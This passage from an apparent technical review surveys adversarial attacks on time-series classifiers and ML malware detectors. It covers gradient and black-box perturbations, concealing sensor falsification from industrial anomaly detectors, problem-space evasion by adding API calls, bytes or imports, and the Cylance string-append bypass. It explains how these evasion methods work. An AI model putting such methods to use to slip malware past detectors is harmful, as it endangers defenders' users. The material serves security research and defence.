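The one-step attack reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterative attack by 56.89%, apparently in percentage points. Accuracy fell on every dataset except the smallest, where the network was right only 30% of the time before the attacks. When the network had to sort recordings of coffee beans into Arabica and the cheaper Robusta, the one-step attack cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%, which a dishonest seller might exploit to pass off Robusta as Arabica.

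The short-series exception was a set of Italian electricity-demand records with only 24 readings each. It was the second hardest dataset for both attacks, which needed an ε of at least 0.3 to succeed. By contrast, the attacks reduced accuracy by 57.9% and 70.2% on FordA, a set of engine recordings with 500 readings each. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute the exception to fewer readings leaving less room for change, much as in the linear example.

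Length is only part of the explanation. Household-appliance recordings had 720 readings, more than FordA, but the reductions were smaller, at 38.4% and 57%. Three of the six datasets hardest to attack were simulated, and their designers may have made the classes unusually distinct. Shortening the recordings within one dataset and retraining the network each time would be a better test of length.

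The team also gave the altered series to a second, fully convolutional network, whose gradients they had not used. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% and 42.8%, so an attacker may not need the target's gradients. But the two networks had similar designs and the same training data. A vendor's model would probably differ more from an attacker's.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues name malware detection on smartphones as a critical use of such classifiers, and suggest that a hacker could disguise an Android application by manipulating its data. They did not test this, and none of the 85 datasets contains malware. They support the Android claim by citing Tobiyama's 2016 work, which concerns Windows process logs. A companion paper, *Malware process estimation method by multistage Deep Neural Networks* (Tobiyama, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2016), describes recording 544 logs on Windows XP machines. The entries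 are operations such as reading a file, so adding 0.1 to one has no meaning. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' citation for the use of residual networks in malware detection is a paper on classifying road surfaces with a smartphone sensor.

The 2019 experiments show that deep networks for numerical time series can be very sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. The experiments did not measure how easily anyone could evade a malware detector.

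### Attacks without the target's gradients

Vendors do not publish their models' gradients. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, tested a black-box attacker who can see only the label that the target assigns to each series. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker collects series that were not in the target's training data and obtains the target's label for each.
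2. The attacker trains a substitute network, the student, to reproduce those labels.
3. The attacker trains a third network, the generator, to turn a series into one that the student misclassifies. Training also penalises the distance from the original.

The generator's output then goes to the real target. Karim's team ran this attack on 42 UCR datasets against a fully convolutional network and a much older method, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training example. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had suggested that the older method, which has no gradients to follow, might lead to more robust classifiers. But on most of the datasets, the black-box attack succeeded on more series against the older method than against the network.

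Karim and colleagues conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but the number of successful attacks varied widely. Against the network, the black-box attack succeeded on 761 series in one dataset of engine recordings and on ten or fewer in 20 others. In one dataset, it succeeded on none until the team changed the target label. Because the datasets differ in size, these counts do not show success rates.

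The changes were also larger than in the earlier experiments. For the network on FordA, the mean squared change was 0.113, or about 0.34 per reading. If both teams used the archive's usual scaling, that is more than three times the maximum Ismail Fawaz's team allowed.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, also train a generator, but mainly to save time. The iterative method has to calculate gradients for every new series, whereas a trained generator G produces the change directly:

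x′ = x + ε · sign(G(x)).

During training, the smooth function tanh replaces the sign function, which has no useful gradient. An iterative version applies the generator repeatedly in smaller steps.

The experiments tested attacks on a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer, using three two-class UCR datasets. The table summarises the fooling rate (the share of test series whose label changed) over the nine combinations of dataset and network. The averages are calculated from the published results.

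| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 47.5% | 6.4% | 87.6% |
| Gradient sign, iterative | 79.9% | 11.3% | 98.9% |
| GENADA, one step | 70.8% | 18.5% | 97.3% |
| GENADA, iterative | 73.7% | 53.0% | 90.7% |

The generators did nearly as well as the iterative gradient attack, and at least one version beat it in three of the nine combinations. This comparison favours GENADA somewhat, because the published figures are the best across several generator designs. In one combination, the iterative gradient attack fooled the target on 11.3% of the series and the one-step attack on 36.1%. More steps should not make an attack that much weaker, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned there. The attacks were also allowed to make large changes to the series, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4.

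Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, but that is true only after the generator is trained. The basic training procedure calculates gradients through the target classifier. A variant learns to imitate stored results of the iterative attack, but producing those results also required the gradients. GENADA is therefore better evidence that attacks can be fast than that an outsider can carry them out. Speed matters when an attacker has to alter readings as they arrive.

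### Plausible noise at a particle accelerator

All these experiments used values of ε chosen for convenience. A study at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, instead based ε on the noise from real sensors. The study, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026), examined a convolutional network that helps operators position a crystal at the Large Hadron Collider. The crystal deflects stray particles into an absorber before they can damage the machine. As the crystal rotates, two monitors record particle losses, and the network classifies each stretch of the recording by whether the crystal is at the right angle.

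There is no malicious attacker in this case. The team used an attack to find the worst noise that could plausibly occur. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately, so the permitted change has two parts:

change at time t in monitor c = shared limit · u(t) + separate limit · v(t, c),

where u and v can take any values between −1 and 1. The main test set the shared limit at 0.10 and the separate limit at 0.02 standard deviations of each monitor's signal. The team considered this a cautious upper bound on normal sensor fluctuations.

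The classifier was right on 93.9% of 296 unaltered test windows. Its robust accuracy, the share of windows on which an attack failed, was 79.4% against an iterative gradient attack and 83.8% against the same kind of attack in a different software package. These are optimistic estimates, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

Fink and colleagues then trained the network further on altered examples. Robust accuracy rose at every noise level they tested, and accuracy on unaltered data did not fall.

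| Shared / separate limit | Original network | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 / 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 / 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Even after this training, the attack succeeded on more than 40% of windows at the highest noise level.

The study also found that an evaluation can badly underestimate robustness if it ignores preprocessing. Before classification, software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and fills unused places with zeros. If an attack adds 0.1 to just one of the rescaled numbers, their mean is no longer 0, and no real signal could have produced them. Under an attack that ignored these rules and used a single limit for both monitors, robust accuracy appeared to be only 9.5%. It was 76.7% when the team checked the attack's results against the actual preprocessing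 and noise limits. Most of the apparent successes were impossible or had no effect on the deployed system.

Finally, the team tried to make an error persist across the overlapping windows that the classifier examines, each of which starts later than the last. On one recording, a single plausible disturbance changed the result from the correct angle to a wrong one throughout a targeted run of 16 windows. This was only a demonstration, but it is a reason not to count overlapping windows as independent chances to catch an attack.

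### Series that shift or stretch

Defences for time-series classifiers mostly come from image research too. Abdu-Aguye (2025), in *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*, argues that they transfer poorly because time series differ from images in structure and meaning. The same objection applies to the standard definition's distance measure.

The series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 contain the same peak, but it comes one step later in the second. Their distance is 5 in the maximum norm and about 7.1 in the Euclidean norm, far beyond any of the limits above. If the numbers are power readings, the device may simply have started the same task a moment later.

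Dynamic time warping is a measure of similarity that allows for such delays. It pairs the readings of two series, q and c, in order. One reading can be paired with several neighbouring readings in the other series, but pairs cannot cross, every reading must have a partner, and the two series must start and end together. The distance is the smallest total difference that any such pairing can achieve:

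DTW(q, c) = min √(sum of (q(i) − c(j))² over all pairs i, j).

This distance is 0 for the two series with the shifted peak. Karim's team used the same measure to find the most similar training example in the older classifier they attacked.

Dynamic time warping can always pair each reading with the one at the same position, so for two series of equal length, the warping distance is never greater than the Euclidean distance. A warping limit of ε therefore permits every series that a Euclidean limit of ε permits, and usually many more. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) calls these additional examples blind spots of the Euclidean measure. A robustness test or mathematical guarantee that covers only small Euclidean changes can miss an attack that works by delaying an action.

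But warping can also treat important differences as harmless. The series 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 have a warping distance of 0 as well, although the first is a brief burst of work and the second a sustained load. On a machine under attack by ransomware, the first could be the encryption of one file and the second the encryption of a whole folder. Researchers can limit how far apart in time two paired readings may be, but they need to know the application to choose the limit, so no general measure of distance can determine whether two recordings mean the same thing.

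### Which readings an attacker can change

The standard definition also lets the attacker change every reading, but an intruder in a factory or waterworks may control only the connections to a few sensors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2019) studies an intruder who disrupts such a plant and falsifies sensor readings to hide the damage.

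The detector in their study is an autoencoder, a network that compresses all current readings and then reconstructs them. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it reconstructs abnormal readings poorly. The detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error between the readings and their reconstruction is too large. The intruder can falsify at most k of the n readings and must keep this error low. The size of each change is not limited, because nobody compares the false readings with the true ones. They only need to look normal.

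Erba's team found that replaying old, normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the intruder controlled at least 95% of the readings. The detector benefits from the physical connections between sensors. For example, a replayed water level that stays constant conflicts with an unaltered flow meter reading that shows water leaving the tank.

More careful attacks took the connections into account. In data from a water-distribution system with 82 sensors and control devices, falsifying four readings to conceal an attack reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12%. One version of the method used full knowledge of the detector. A black-box version learned from intercepted data what normal readings look like. It never queried the detector, because a failed attempt could have set off the alarm. This version also worked against recurrent and convolutional detectors. Erba and colleagues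 ran their attacks on a real industrial test installation and produced the false readings within milliseconds.

The assumption that an attacker has sensor access is therefore realistic in some industrial systems, especially where old equipment cannot authenticate its messages. Authenticating every sensor signal would prevent tampering between the sensor and the control centre, but not on the computer that runs the detector.

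A malware detector that measures power from outside the device, like the one for the pharmaceutical compounder, is harder to evade because malware on the device cannot edit the recording directly. The malware can raise the power draw by doing extra work, but it can lower it only by doing less or waiting. The gradient-sign attack requires a precise rise or fall at every reading, including readings taken while other programs are using the processor. An altered recording that evades detection therefore does not prove that a program could produce it.

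Hardware counters give less protection if the software that reads them runs on the infected machine. Malware with full control of that machine could in principle falsify the counts before they reach the detector, much as the intruder in the waterworks does with sensor readings. If the malware lacks that control, its author has to change how it behaves without stopping it from doing its harmful work.

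## Evading a malware detector without breaking the program

A malware author can change the model's input only by changing the program, because the security product extracts the input from it. That input may be the file's bytes, a list of imported functions or an execution trace. An author who knows which trace would get a low score still has to write a program that produces that trace and also encrypts the victim's files. Researchers call the set of possible model inputs the feature space and the set of real, runnable programs the problem space.

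Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define evasion in the problem space formally. Let z be a malicious program and φ (phi) the procedure that extracts its features. The detector catches the program if the model's score f(φ(z)) is at least the threshold τ. The attacker looks for a transformation T that turns z into another program, T(z), for which

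f(φ(T(z))) < τ.

T(z) must also run and do the same harmful work as z. The attacker can change the program, but not the extraction procedure or the model.

### Features that no program has

A gradient-sign attack calculates a change to the model's input. An attacker can apply that change directly to an image, because the pixels are the input and each one can change independently. With a program, the attacker has to find a program that has the altered features. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and for software it usually has no exact solution.

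Ransomware may open a document, read it, encrypt the contents and write them back. The network represents each API call as an embedding, so following the gradient may lead to a row of numbers that lies between two calls and represents neither. Replacing it with the nearest real call could give a trace in which the program writes to a document before opening it, which a working program would not do. Deleting the encryption call might lower the detector's score most, and a working program could produce the resulting trace, but that program would not be ransomware.

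Changes to a program also have side effects. Suppose the attacker wants to add a function that is common in benign software. The function needs valid parameters and perhaps other code that it depends on, and all of these may change further features. The result is

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η (eta) the side effects. If a program scores 5, the threshold is 0 and δ contributes −7, the attacker expects a score of −2. If the supporting code happens to contribute 3, the score is 1 and the detector still catches the program. Attackers generally cannot calculate η in advance, so they have to make a change, extract the features again and check.

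Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if some permitted change to the features evades the model. They also prove that if such a change exists, and every permitted feature change corresponds to a known change in a working program, the attacker is certain to succeed. This kind of correspondence holds for images but rarely for software. An attack tested only on lists of features therefore reveals a possible weakness, which there may be no program able to exploit.

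A model that resists every change of up to ten features may still fail against a malware author who can add hundreds. A robustness test in feature space is informative only if it covers every change the author could make to a real program.

### Four constraints on the altered program

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone designing or judging such an attack should state. One is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make automatically. In malware research, these are often limited to additions, since removing an instruction or an API call could break the program. An attacker with the source code has more options than one with only the finished file.

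An altered program preserves semantics if it keeps the behaviour that matters to the attacker. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Researchers therefore run the original and altered versions through the same tests and compare the results, so the reliability of a claim that malware "still works" depends on how well those tests cover that behaviour.

Plausibility means that the altered program looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Software that checks the time 5,000 times before opening each file may run perfectly, but an analyst would notice. This constraint is hard to test automatically, and it matters less in a product that releases low-scoring programs without human review, since an analyst might look at the program only after it has done damage.

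The last constraint, robustness to preprocessing, requires the altered program T(z) to pass unchanged through any clean-up applied before the model scores it. For a clean-up step A, this means A(T(z)) = T(z). For example, a defender who removes unused code also removes any disguise made of unused code. Some earlier attacks on Android malware detectors added entries to an app's list of declared permissions. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a defender can detect the permissions that the app never uses and undo the attack.

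To test whether an attacker could satisfy all four constraints, the researchers altered Android malware, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. They copied code from benign apps into malicious ones and made sure that the copied code never ran. Their target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions and web addresses. With full knowledge of the model, the attack evaded DREBIN 100% of the time, excluding apps on which the program-analysis software failed, and took a few minutes per app on average. It was just as successful against a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its decision over more features, although it had to add more of them. To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers tested only that they installed and started in an emulator.

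Code that never runs can mislead a static detector, but it does not appear in an execution trace. Code added to change the trace has to run, which takes time and might interfere with the rest of the program.

### Mimicry of normal behaviour

The idea of hiding harmful actions among normal ones is older than deep-network detectors. By 2002, researchers had built monitors that recorded a program's system calls, which are its requests to the core of the operating system. A monitor learned which short sequences of calls a particular program normally made and raised an alarm when it recorded unfamiliar ones. It was meant to catch intruders who had exploited a flaw in a program such as a mail server and were running commands through its process.

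In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) introduced the mimicry attack, in which the intruder disguises the intrusion so that the monitor accepts it. They developed a theoretical framework for assessing how well a monitor resists such attacks, used it to break one published monitor, and confirmed the result by attacking a working implementation. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) summarises the techniques as adding system calls that have no effect and replacing some calls with equivalent ones.

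Suppose a monitor accepts any trace in which every pair of neighbouring calls also occurred in training, and the training pairs were AB, BC and CD. An intruder who needs call A and then call D would set off the alarm with the trace A, D, because the pair AD did not occur in training. If B and C have no effect that matters, the intruder can reach the same goal without an alarm by using A, B, C, D, which contains only pairs from training.

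Wagner and Soto's intruder had to imitate the one program that the monitor had learned. Malware that faces a general classifier can resemble any kind of benign software. But the classifier has also learned from malware, so the harmful calls themselves may count as evidence.

### Outweighing the suspicious calls

If a classifier adds up evidence from a whole trace, an attacker can leave the harmful calls in place and add harmless ones to outweigh them. For example, a detector might flag any trace with a total score above 0. A trace with four suspicious calls scoring +3 each and six other calls scoring −1 each has a total of 12 − 6 = +6, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds seven harmless calls scoring −1 each, the total falls to −1 and the detector no longer flags the trace.

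| Trace | Calls at +3 | Calls at −1 | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | +6 | Yes |
| With seven added calls | 4 | 13 | −1 | No |

Six added calls would have been just enough, because they would have brought the total to 0 and the detector flags only totals above 0. The four suspicious calls are still there and do the same damage.

A call's score can also depend on the calls next to it. Suppose each suspicious call scores +3 when it comes directly after one particular call, and 0 otherwise. A harmless call placed between the two removes those 3 points and scores −1 itself, so it lowers the total by 4. Two such additions lower the total from +6 to −2. An attacker who knows where to add calls may therefore need far fewer.

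Dilution has no effect on a detector that counts only suspicious evidence. If the toy detector ignored negative scores, the total would stay at 12 no matter how many harmless calls the attacker added. Monotone detectors, whose scores can never fall when content is added, work this way. The drawback is that a backup tool with the same four calls among thousands of harmless ones would also score 12.

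### From altered traces to altered programs

Early attacks on classifiers that use API calls mostly worked in feature space. In Hu and Tan's MalGAN, a generator network learned to alter lists of yes-or-no features by training against a substitute for the unknown detector, much as Karim's team later did with time series. The generator could add features but never remove any, to preserve the malware's function. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues note in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) that Hu and Tan did not show how to carry the altered features over to real Windows files. In 2017, Hu and Tan also published black-box attacks on recurrent networks. Digregorio and colleagues place both works in a group that often overlooked how few API calls an attacker can actually use.

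In 2018, Rosenberg and colleagues took a step towards the problem space with a tool that changed the malware itself, adding API calls with valid parameters that did not affect what the program did. They developed the attack against recurrent networks without access to the target's internals, and it also transferred to conventional classifiers. According to Digregorio and colleagues, all the modified programs kept their function.

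Rosenberg's team counted an attack as successful if the altered trace fooled the detector, but did not rerun the altered program to check whether its new trace would also fool the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise the attack because it left signs in the program that a simple check could detect without machine learning. They also argue that a defender could remove the calls that had no effect by analysing the program as it ran.

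### When the next run is different

A program rarely produces exactly the same trace twice. Its calls depend on the available memory, the state of the network and what other programs are doing. If it has several threads (parts that run at the same time), the operating system may interleave their calls differently on each run. Some malware is also designed to wait or make random choices.

This makes evasion harder because the attacker calculates the additions from traces already observed. In the dilution example, seven added calls were enough for a run with four suspicious calls. If the next run contains five suspicious and five harmless calls, its total before the additions is 15 − 5 = +10. The seven added calls reduce it only to +3, and the detector flags the program. If the model takes order into account, the added calls can also end up in places where they have little effect.

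Digregorio and colleagues designed Tarallo to deal with this problem. It calculates which API call to add, and where in the trace to add it, to lower the score most. It then changes the program file so that the program makes those calls, without needing the source code. The researchers tested Tarallo against two published detectors that combine convolution with an LSTM. The detector by Li and colleagues uses the type of each call, and the one by Zhang and colleagues also uses the calls' arguments.

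The first experiment gave the attacker full knowledge of Li's detector and altered only recorded traces, which came from 2,708 malicious programs that the detector had caught. Digregorio and colleagues compared Tarallo with Rosenberg's method and with calls added at random, limiting how much each method could add to a trace.

| Limit on additions | Tarallo | Rosenberg's method | Random calls |
|---|---|---|---|
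| 20% | 97.4% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 85.6% | 36.7% |
| 70% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% |

Tarallo needed 27 added calls on average, compared with 202 for Rosenberg's method. Half of the programs needed 12 or fewer with Tarallo, so a minority that needed many more must have raised the average. Choosing good positions helped most under the strictest limit. Under the loosest limit, even random additions changed the label of 70% of the traces, which suggests that the detector was sensitive to almost any large addition.

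In the second experiment, Digregorio and colleagues altered the programs themselves and ran them again, counting a run as successful only if the new trace evaded the detector. Tarallo could now add only calls that the program already imported, that were safe to make and that the sandbox recorded. To deal with variation between runs, the team first tried using the longest of five recorded traces, because it contained the most information. They also tried looking for additions that worked on all the recorded traces at once.

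The table shows the share of runs that evaded Li's detector when the attacker again had full knowledge of the model. "Few" means that only about six to nine kinds of call were available for a program, and "any" means that the experiment did not limit the number.

| Kinds of call available | Limit on additions | Based on the longest trace | Based on several traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5% | 72 of 73 (99%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
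| Any | 5% | 249 of 416 (60%) | 629 of 723 (87%) |
| Any | 20% | 455 of 800 (57%) | 837 of 1,120 (75%) |
| Any | 120% | 806 of 1,414 (57%) | 1,018 of 1,571 (65%) |

Tarallo's success rate of "up to 99%" for real programs comes from 73 runs in the most favourable setting, which cover only about 15 programs at five runs each. Success rates of 57–87% are more representative of this experiment.

Digregorio and colleagues attribute the lower success with more freedom to variation between runs. Programs with more kinds of call available vary more from run to run, and when there are more additions, this variation has more chances to move some of them out of place. The rows also cover different groups of programs, because Tarallo could attack more programs when it had a higher limit, so the percentages do not show how a fixed set of malware would fare as the limit rises.

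Working from several traces was better in every setting except the narrowest one, where there was little variation. The two approaches also tended to succeed on different programs. In a test with generous limits, both approaches succeeded on only about 15% of the programs for which Tarallo found a solution.

A defender could in principle use the variation too, by running each program several times and blocking it if any run looks malicious. If 57% of runs evade the detector and the runs of one program are independent, the chance that all five of five runs evade it is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. Real runs are unlikely to be independent, because some programs probably evade the detector nearly every time. Five runs would also take five times as much computing time and give each benign program five chances to cause a false alarm.

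Tarallo was less successful in the black-box test. Digregorio and colleagues calculated the additions for Li's detector and then tested the new traces on Zhang's. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it, depending on the approach and the threshold, even though Zhang's detector also uses arguments, which Tarallo does not try to optimise. Digregorio and colleagues had planned to use a false positive rate of 0.1%, but at that setting the detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware, so they lowered the threshold until the rate was between 10% and 32.5%. That would be far too high for a product, so the experiment gives little information about how the attack would do against a detector that works well at a usable threshold.

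To test whether the malware still worked, Digregorio and colleagues ran each program five times before altering it and five times after. They collected the API calls and parameters common to all the original runs, and found that these also occurred in the altered runs in 89% of cases. They regard this as a lower bound, since a call may be missing just because of normal variation.

The test could also be too lenient. It ignores the order of the calls, and if the original runs had little in common, an altered program had little to preserve. A program could therefore pass even if its harmful function no longer worked. Digregorio and colleagues report the test's results separately from the evasion rates, so it is unclear how many altered programs both passed the test and evaded the detector.

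All the traces came from sandboxed Windows 7 machines. An attack computed from such traces could be less effective on endpoints, as the detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested were. Digregorio and colleagues did not test Tarallo on endpoints.

### Content that does not affect execution

Altering a file to evade a static detector is easier because the added content does not have to do anything. Researchers have added bytes at the end of a file, in unused spaces inside it and in parts of the header that do not affect execution. These additions change the series of bytes the detector processes without changing the instructions the operating system runs. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes several such attacks.

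In 2018, Kolosnjaji and colleagues published an attack that appended chosen bytes to malware to evade MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response. Adding ordinary content cannot dilute the response to a suspicious part of the file. If a filter responds to that part with 8, its maximum remains at least 8 however much the attacker adds. But the attacker can change MalConv's decision by adding bytes that produce strong responses in filters that the final classifier treats as evidence of benign software.

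The gradient again gives only an approximate answer. It can indicate how the eight numbers in a byte's embedding should change, but the attacker must choose one of 256 byte values, and probably none has an embedding that matches that change exactly. Pierazzi and colleagues describe the attack on MalConv as projecting the added bytes onto the direction of the gradient.

Preserving the program's function is comparatively easy in this kind of attack, but the attack is vulnerable to preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues note that removing redundant bytes would defeat Kolosnjaji's attack, and that its designers did not explicitly consider plausibility. However, a defender cannot simply delete everything at the end of a file, because some legitimate installers store their data there.

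### Twenty extra imports

Another static attack adds functions to the list that a program imports from Windows. The program does not have to call the added functions. Dautartas and colleagues studied such additions in a preprint from May 2026. They collected 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malware and the rest were benign software from five categories, such as office and security tools. The detector used 2,713 yes-or-no features, one for each function that occurred in the collection. It combined random forests with logistic regression and did not use the order of the functions, so it was not a sequence classifier.

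Dautartas and colleagues used a second classifier to find which benign category each malicious file most resembled. A generator network, which could add imports but not remove them, then chose imports that would move the file into that category. For comparison, the team also added that category's most common imports and, separately, random imports. The table gives the detector's recall on malware (its detection rate), averaged over 20 repetitions.

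| Added imports | Chosen for each file | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Malicious files in the collection imported 111 functions on average, so adding 20 is a substantial but not enormous change. Random imports had almost no effect, unlike the random calls in the Tarallo experiment. The detectors and limits differed, but the comparison suggests that the size of an addition is a poor measure of an attack's strength. With 20 chosen imports, 99% of the files that evaded detection ended up in the intended category. This could help an attacker if a security policy trusts some kinds of software more than others, although Dautartas and colleagues did not test such a policy.

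The fall from 87.5% to 30% is an average across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Each test set contained only about 100 malicious files. The original detector was also weak, missing one malicious file in eight before any attack.

Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has similar training data but cannot access the detector's internal parameters. Their attack used more information than that, because they obtained gradients by training a substitute network to reproduce the probabilities the detector assigned to every training file. An outsider would need to query the detector thousands of times to collect these probabilities, and a commercial product may return only a verdict.

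The recall figures come from altered feature lists. Dautartas and colleagues applied the changes to only ten real files, which they used to test commercial scanners. Changing a real file's import list also added new sections to the file. The experimental detector ignored sections, so the new ones could not affect its score, but they might affect a detector that uses more features. A defender could also look for imported functions that no part of the program calls, although some benign programs also have unused imports.

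### Evasion and its close relatives

Adversarial evasion exploits how a particular kind of model reacts to its input, and the malicious content may remain visible. Malware can also escape detection for reasons that have little to do with weaknesses in the model. Of these, packing is most often confused with adversarial evasion. A packed program carries its contents in compressed or encrypted form and restores them when it runs, so static analysis has less information to work with, whatever model a product uses.

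Rosenberg's attack is a borderline case because it repacked the malware as well as adding API calls. Repacking changes the text in the file, which the detector also used. Malware authors who routinely pack their programs are hiding the contents, but they are also attacking the classifier if they choose a form of packing because it lowers the classifier's score. Packing can backfire, as with the byte transformer that flagged compressed files far more often than others.

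Malware that recognises a sandbox and stays inactive evades observation rather than the classifier. Its trace contains no harmful actions, so a model that labels the trace benign is correct about the trace, and a better classifier would not help. A program that does many harmless things before its harmful work can evade either one. If the recording, which lasted five minutes in the Tarallo experiments, ends before the harmful work starts, the program has escaped observation. If the recording includes the harmful calls but the earlier harmless ones outweigh them, the program has evaded the classifier by dilution.

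Aryal and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by when the attack takes place. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning alters its training data. They report that researchers have paid less attention to poisoning because they think attackers are unlikely to have access to training data.

The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for malware detectors because vendors keep collecting new files for training. If vendors label these files using antivirus verdicts, a malicious file that evades every product could enter the next training set as benign. That file would then poison the training data, even if its author never intended to influence training.

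Drift is hardest to separate from evasion when researchers look only at detection rates over time. New programming tools, new versions of Windows and new criminal business models all change what malware looks like, so a detector's accuracy can fall even if nobody has attacked it. To exclude this effect, Pierazzi and colleagues split their Android apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date. They left open how drift and adversarial attacks are related.

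A malware author who knows nothing about machine learning can in effect carry out a slow black-box attack by rewriting a program whenever customers complain that antivirus software blocks it. Each release serves as a query, and the versions that survive are the ones that detectors miss. In the vendor's statistics, this process looks like drift.

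## Do laboratory attacks endanger deployed products?

A vendor could accept every result reported so far and still doubt that its customers are in danger. Most of the experiments attacked a single model outside any product, and criminals have other ways to get malware onto a machine. The conclusion that adversarial evasion endangers the users of a deployed product depends on four premises:

1. Someone can make the product's model misclassify working malware.
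2. Attackers can learn enough about the model to do so.
3. Fooling the model defeats the whole product.
4. Attackers would choose this over cheaper means.

All four have to be true of the same product at the same time, so the conclusion is no stronger than the weakest of them.

### A bypass of a commercial product

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product that used a neural network to label programs malicious or benign. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice, explains that the researchers had isolated properties of the model that let them disguise most known malware. They only had to append certain strings to the file, leaving the malware's own code unchanged. SecurityWeek reported that the strings came from a video game whose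 files the product seemed to favour.

This is the same class of weakness as the dilution of suspicious API calls in the previous section. The malicious part of the file was still there, but evidence of benign software outweighed it. According to the notice, Cylance had combined several models in an unusual way so that the product would also work as a kind of allowlist, and the combination relied too heavily on specific details. The notice treats this as a common weakness of machine learning in general.

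The researchers reported that the attack succeeded on about 85% of the malicious files they tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The notice does not give the number of files in either test. But the attack took so little effort that an attacker who failed with one malicious program could try another, and even an unskilled attacker could apply it to any program without rewriting the program.

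BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's parent company, replied that this was not a universal bypass. It said the technique affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and described three repairs:

- The software that extracts features from a file now checks for signs of tampering.
- The model detects when some features carry a disproportionate weight.
- The features that were easiest to manipulate are gone from the model.

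According to the notice, the patch dates from 21 July, three days after the disclosure. Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks more laborious, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts attackers more than the structure of images does. The experiments with working programs in the previous section have since provided some of that evidence, which mostly supports the center's pessimistic view.

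### How much outsiders can learn

Cylance learned of the attack on the day it became public, so the researchers had found the model's weak features without the vendor's help. The CERT Coordination Center warned that the same method would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

A model that runs on the endpoint is hard to keep secret, because anyone who obtains the product has a copy of the model. Ponte and colleagues point out that vendors often install signatures, and sometimes a static model, on users' machines. They consider it realistic for an attacker to extract either.

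Sometimes an attacker does not have to extract the model because it is already public. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines Magika, a convolutional network that Google had published as open-source software. Gmail used it to identify the type of each attachment and send the attachment to a suitable scanner, such as a PDF scanner. Magika does not detect malware, but it is a sequence classifier. The version studied processes 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

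The researchers suspected that Gmail was running the published version of Magika, and confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results. They therefore had full knowledge of a model in daily use, the white-box setting that sceptics regard as unrealistic. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika processes, made it misidentify the file type in 90% of cases.

Google has since deployed a more robust version, tested on the assumption that a small set of secrets stays hidden from attackers, as keys do in encryption. Against this version, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed in only 20% of cases. Keeping some details secret therefore seems to help even when the general design is public.

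An attacker who cannot obtain a model can send it many inputs and learn from the responses, but the operator can make this difficult. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook detects spam. The first layers of its system are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on repeated queries. The final decision draws on several layers and does not come immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused it. Endpoint antivirus software is easier to probe, because attackers can install it on their own machines and observe which programs it blocks.

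An attacker's knowledge of a model also goes out of date. Within days of the disclosure, BlackBerry removed the features that Skylight Cyber had exploited. But it could act so quickly only because the researchers published their attack, and a criminal would have kept it secret.

### A model inside a larger system

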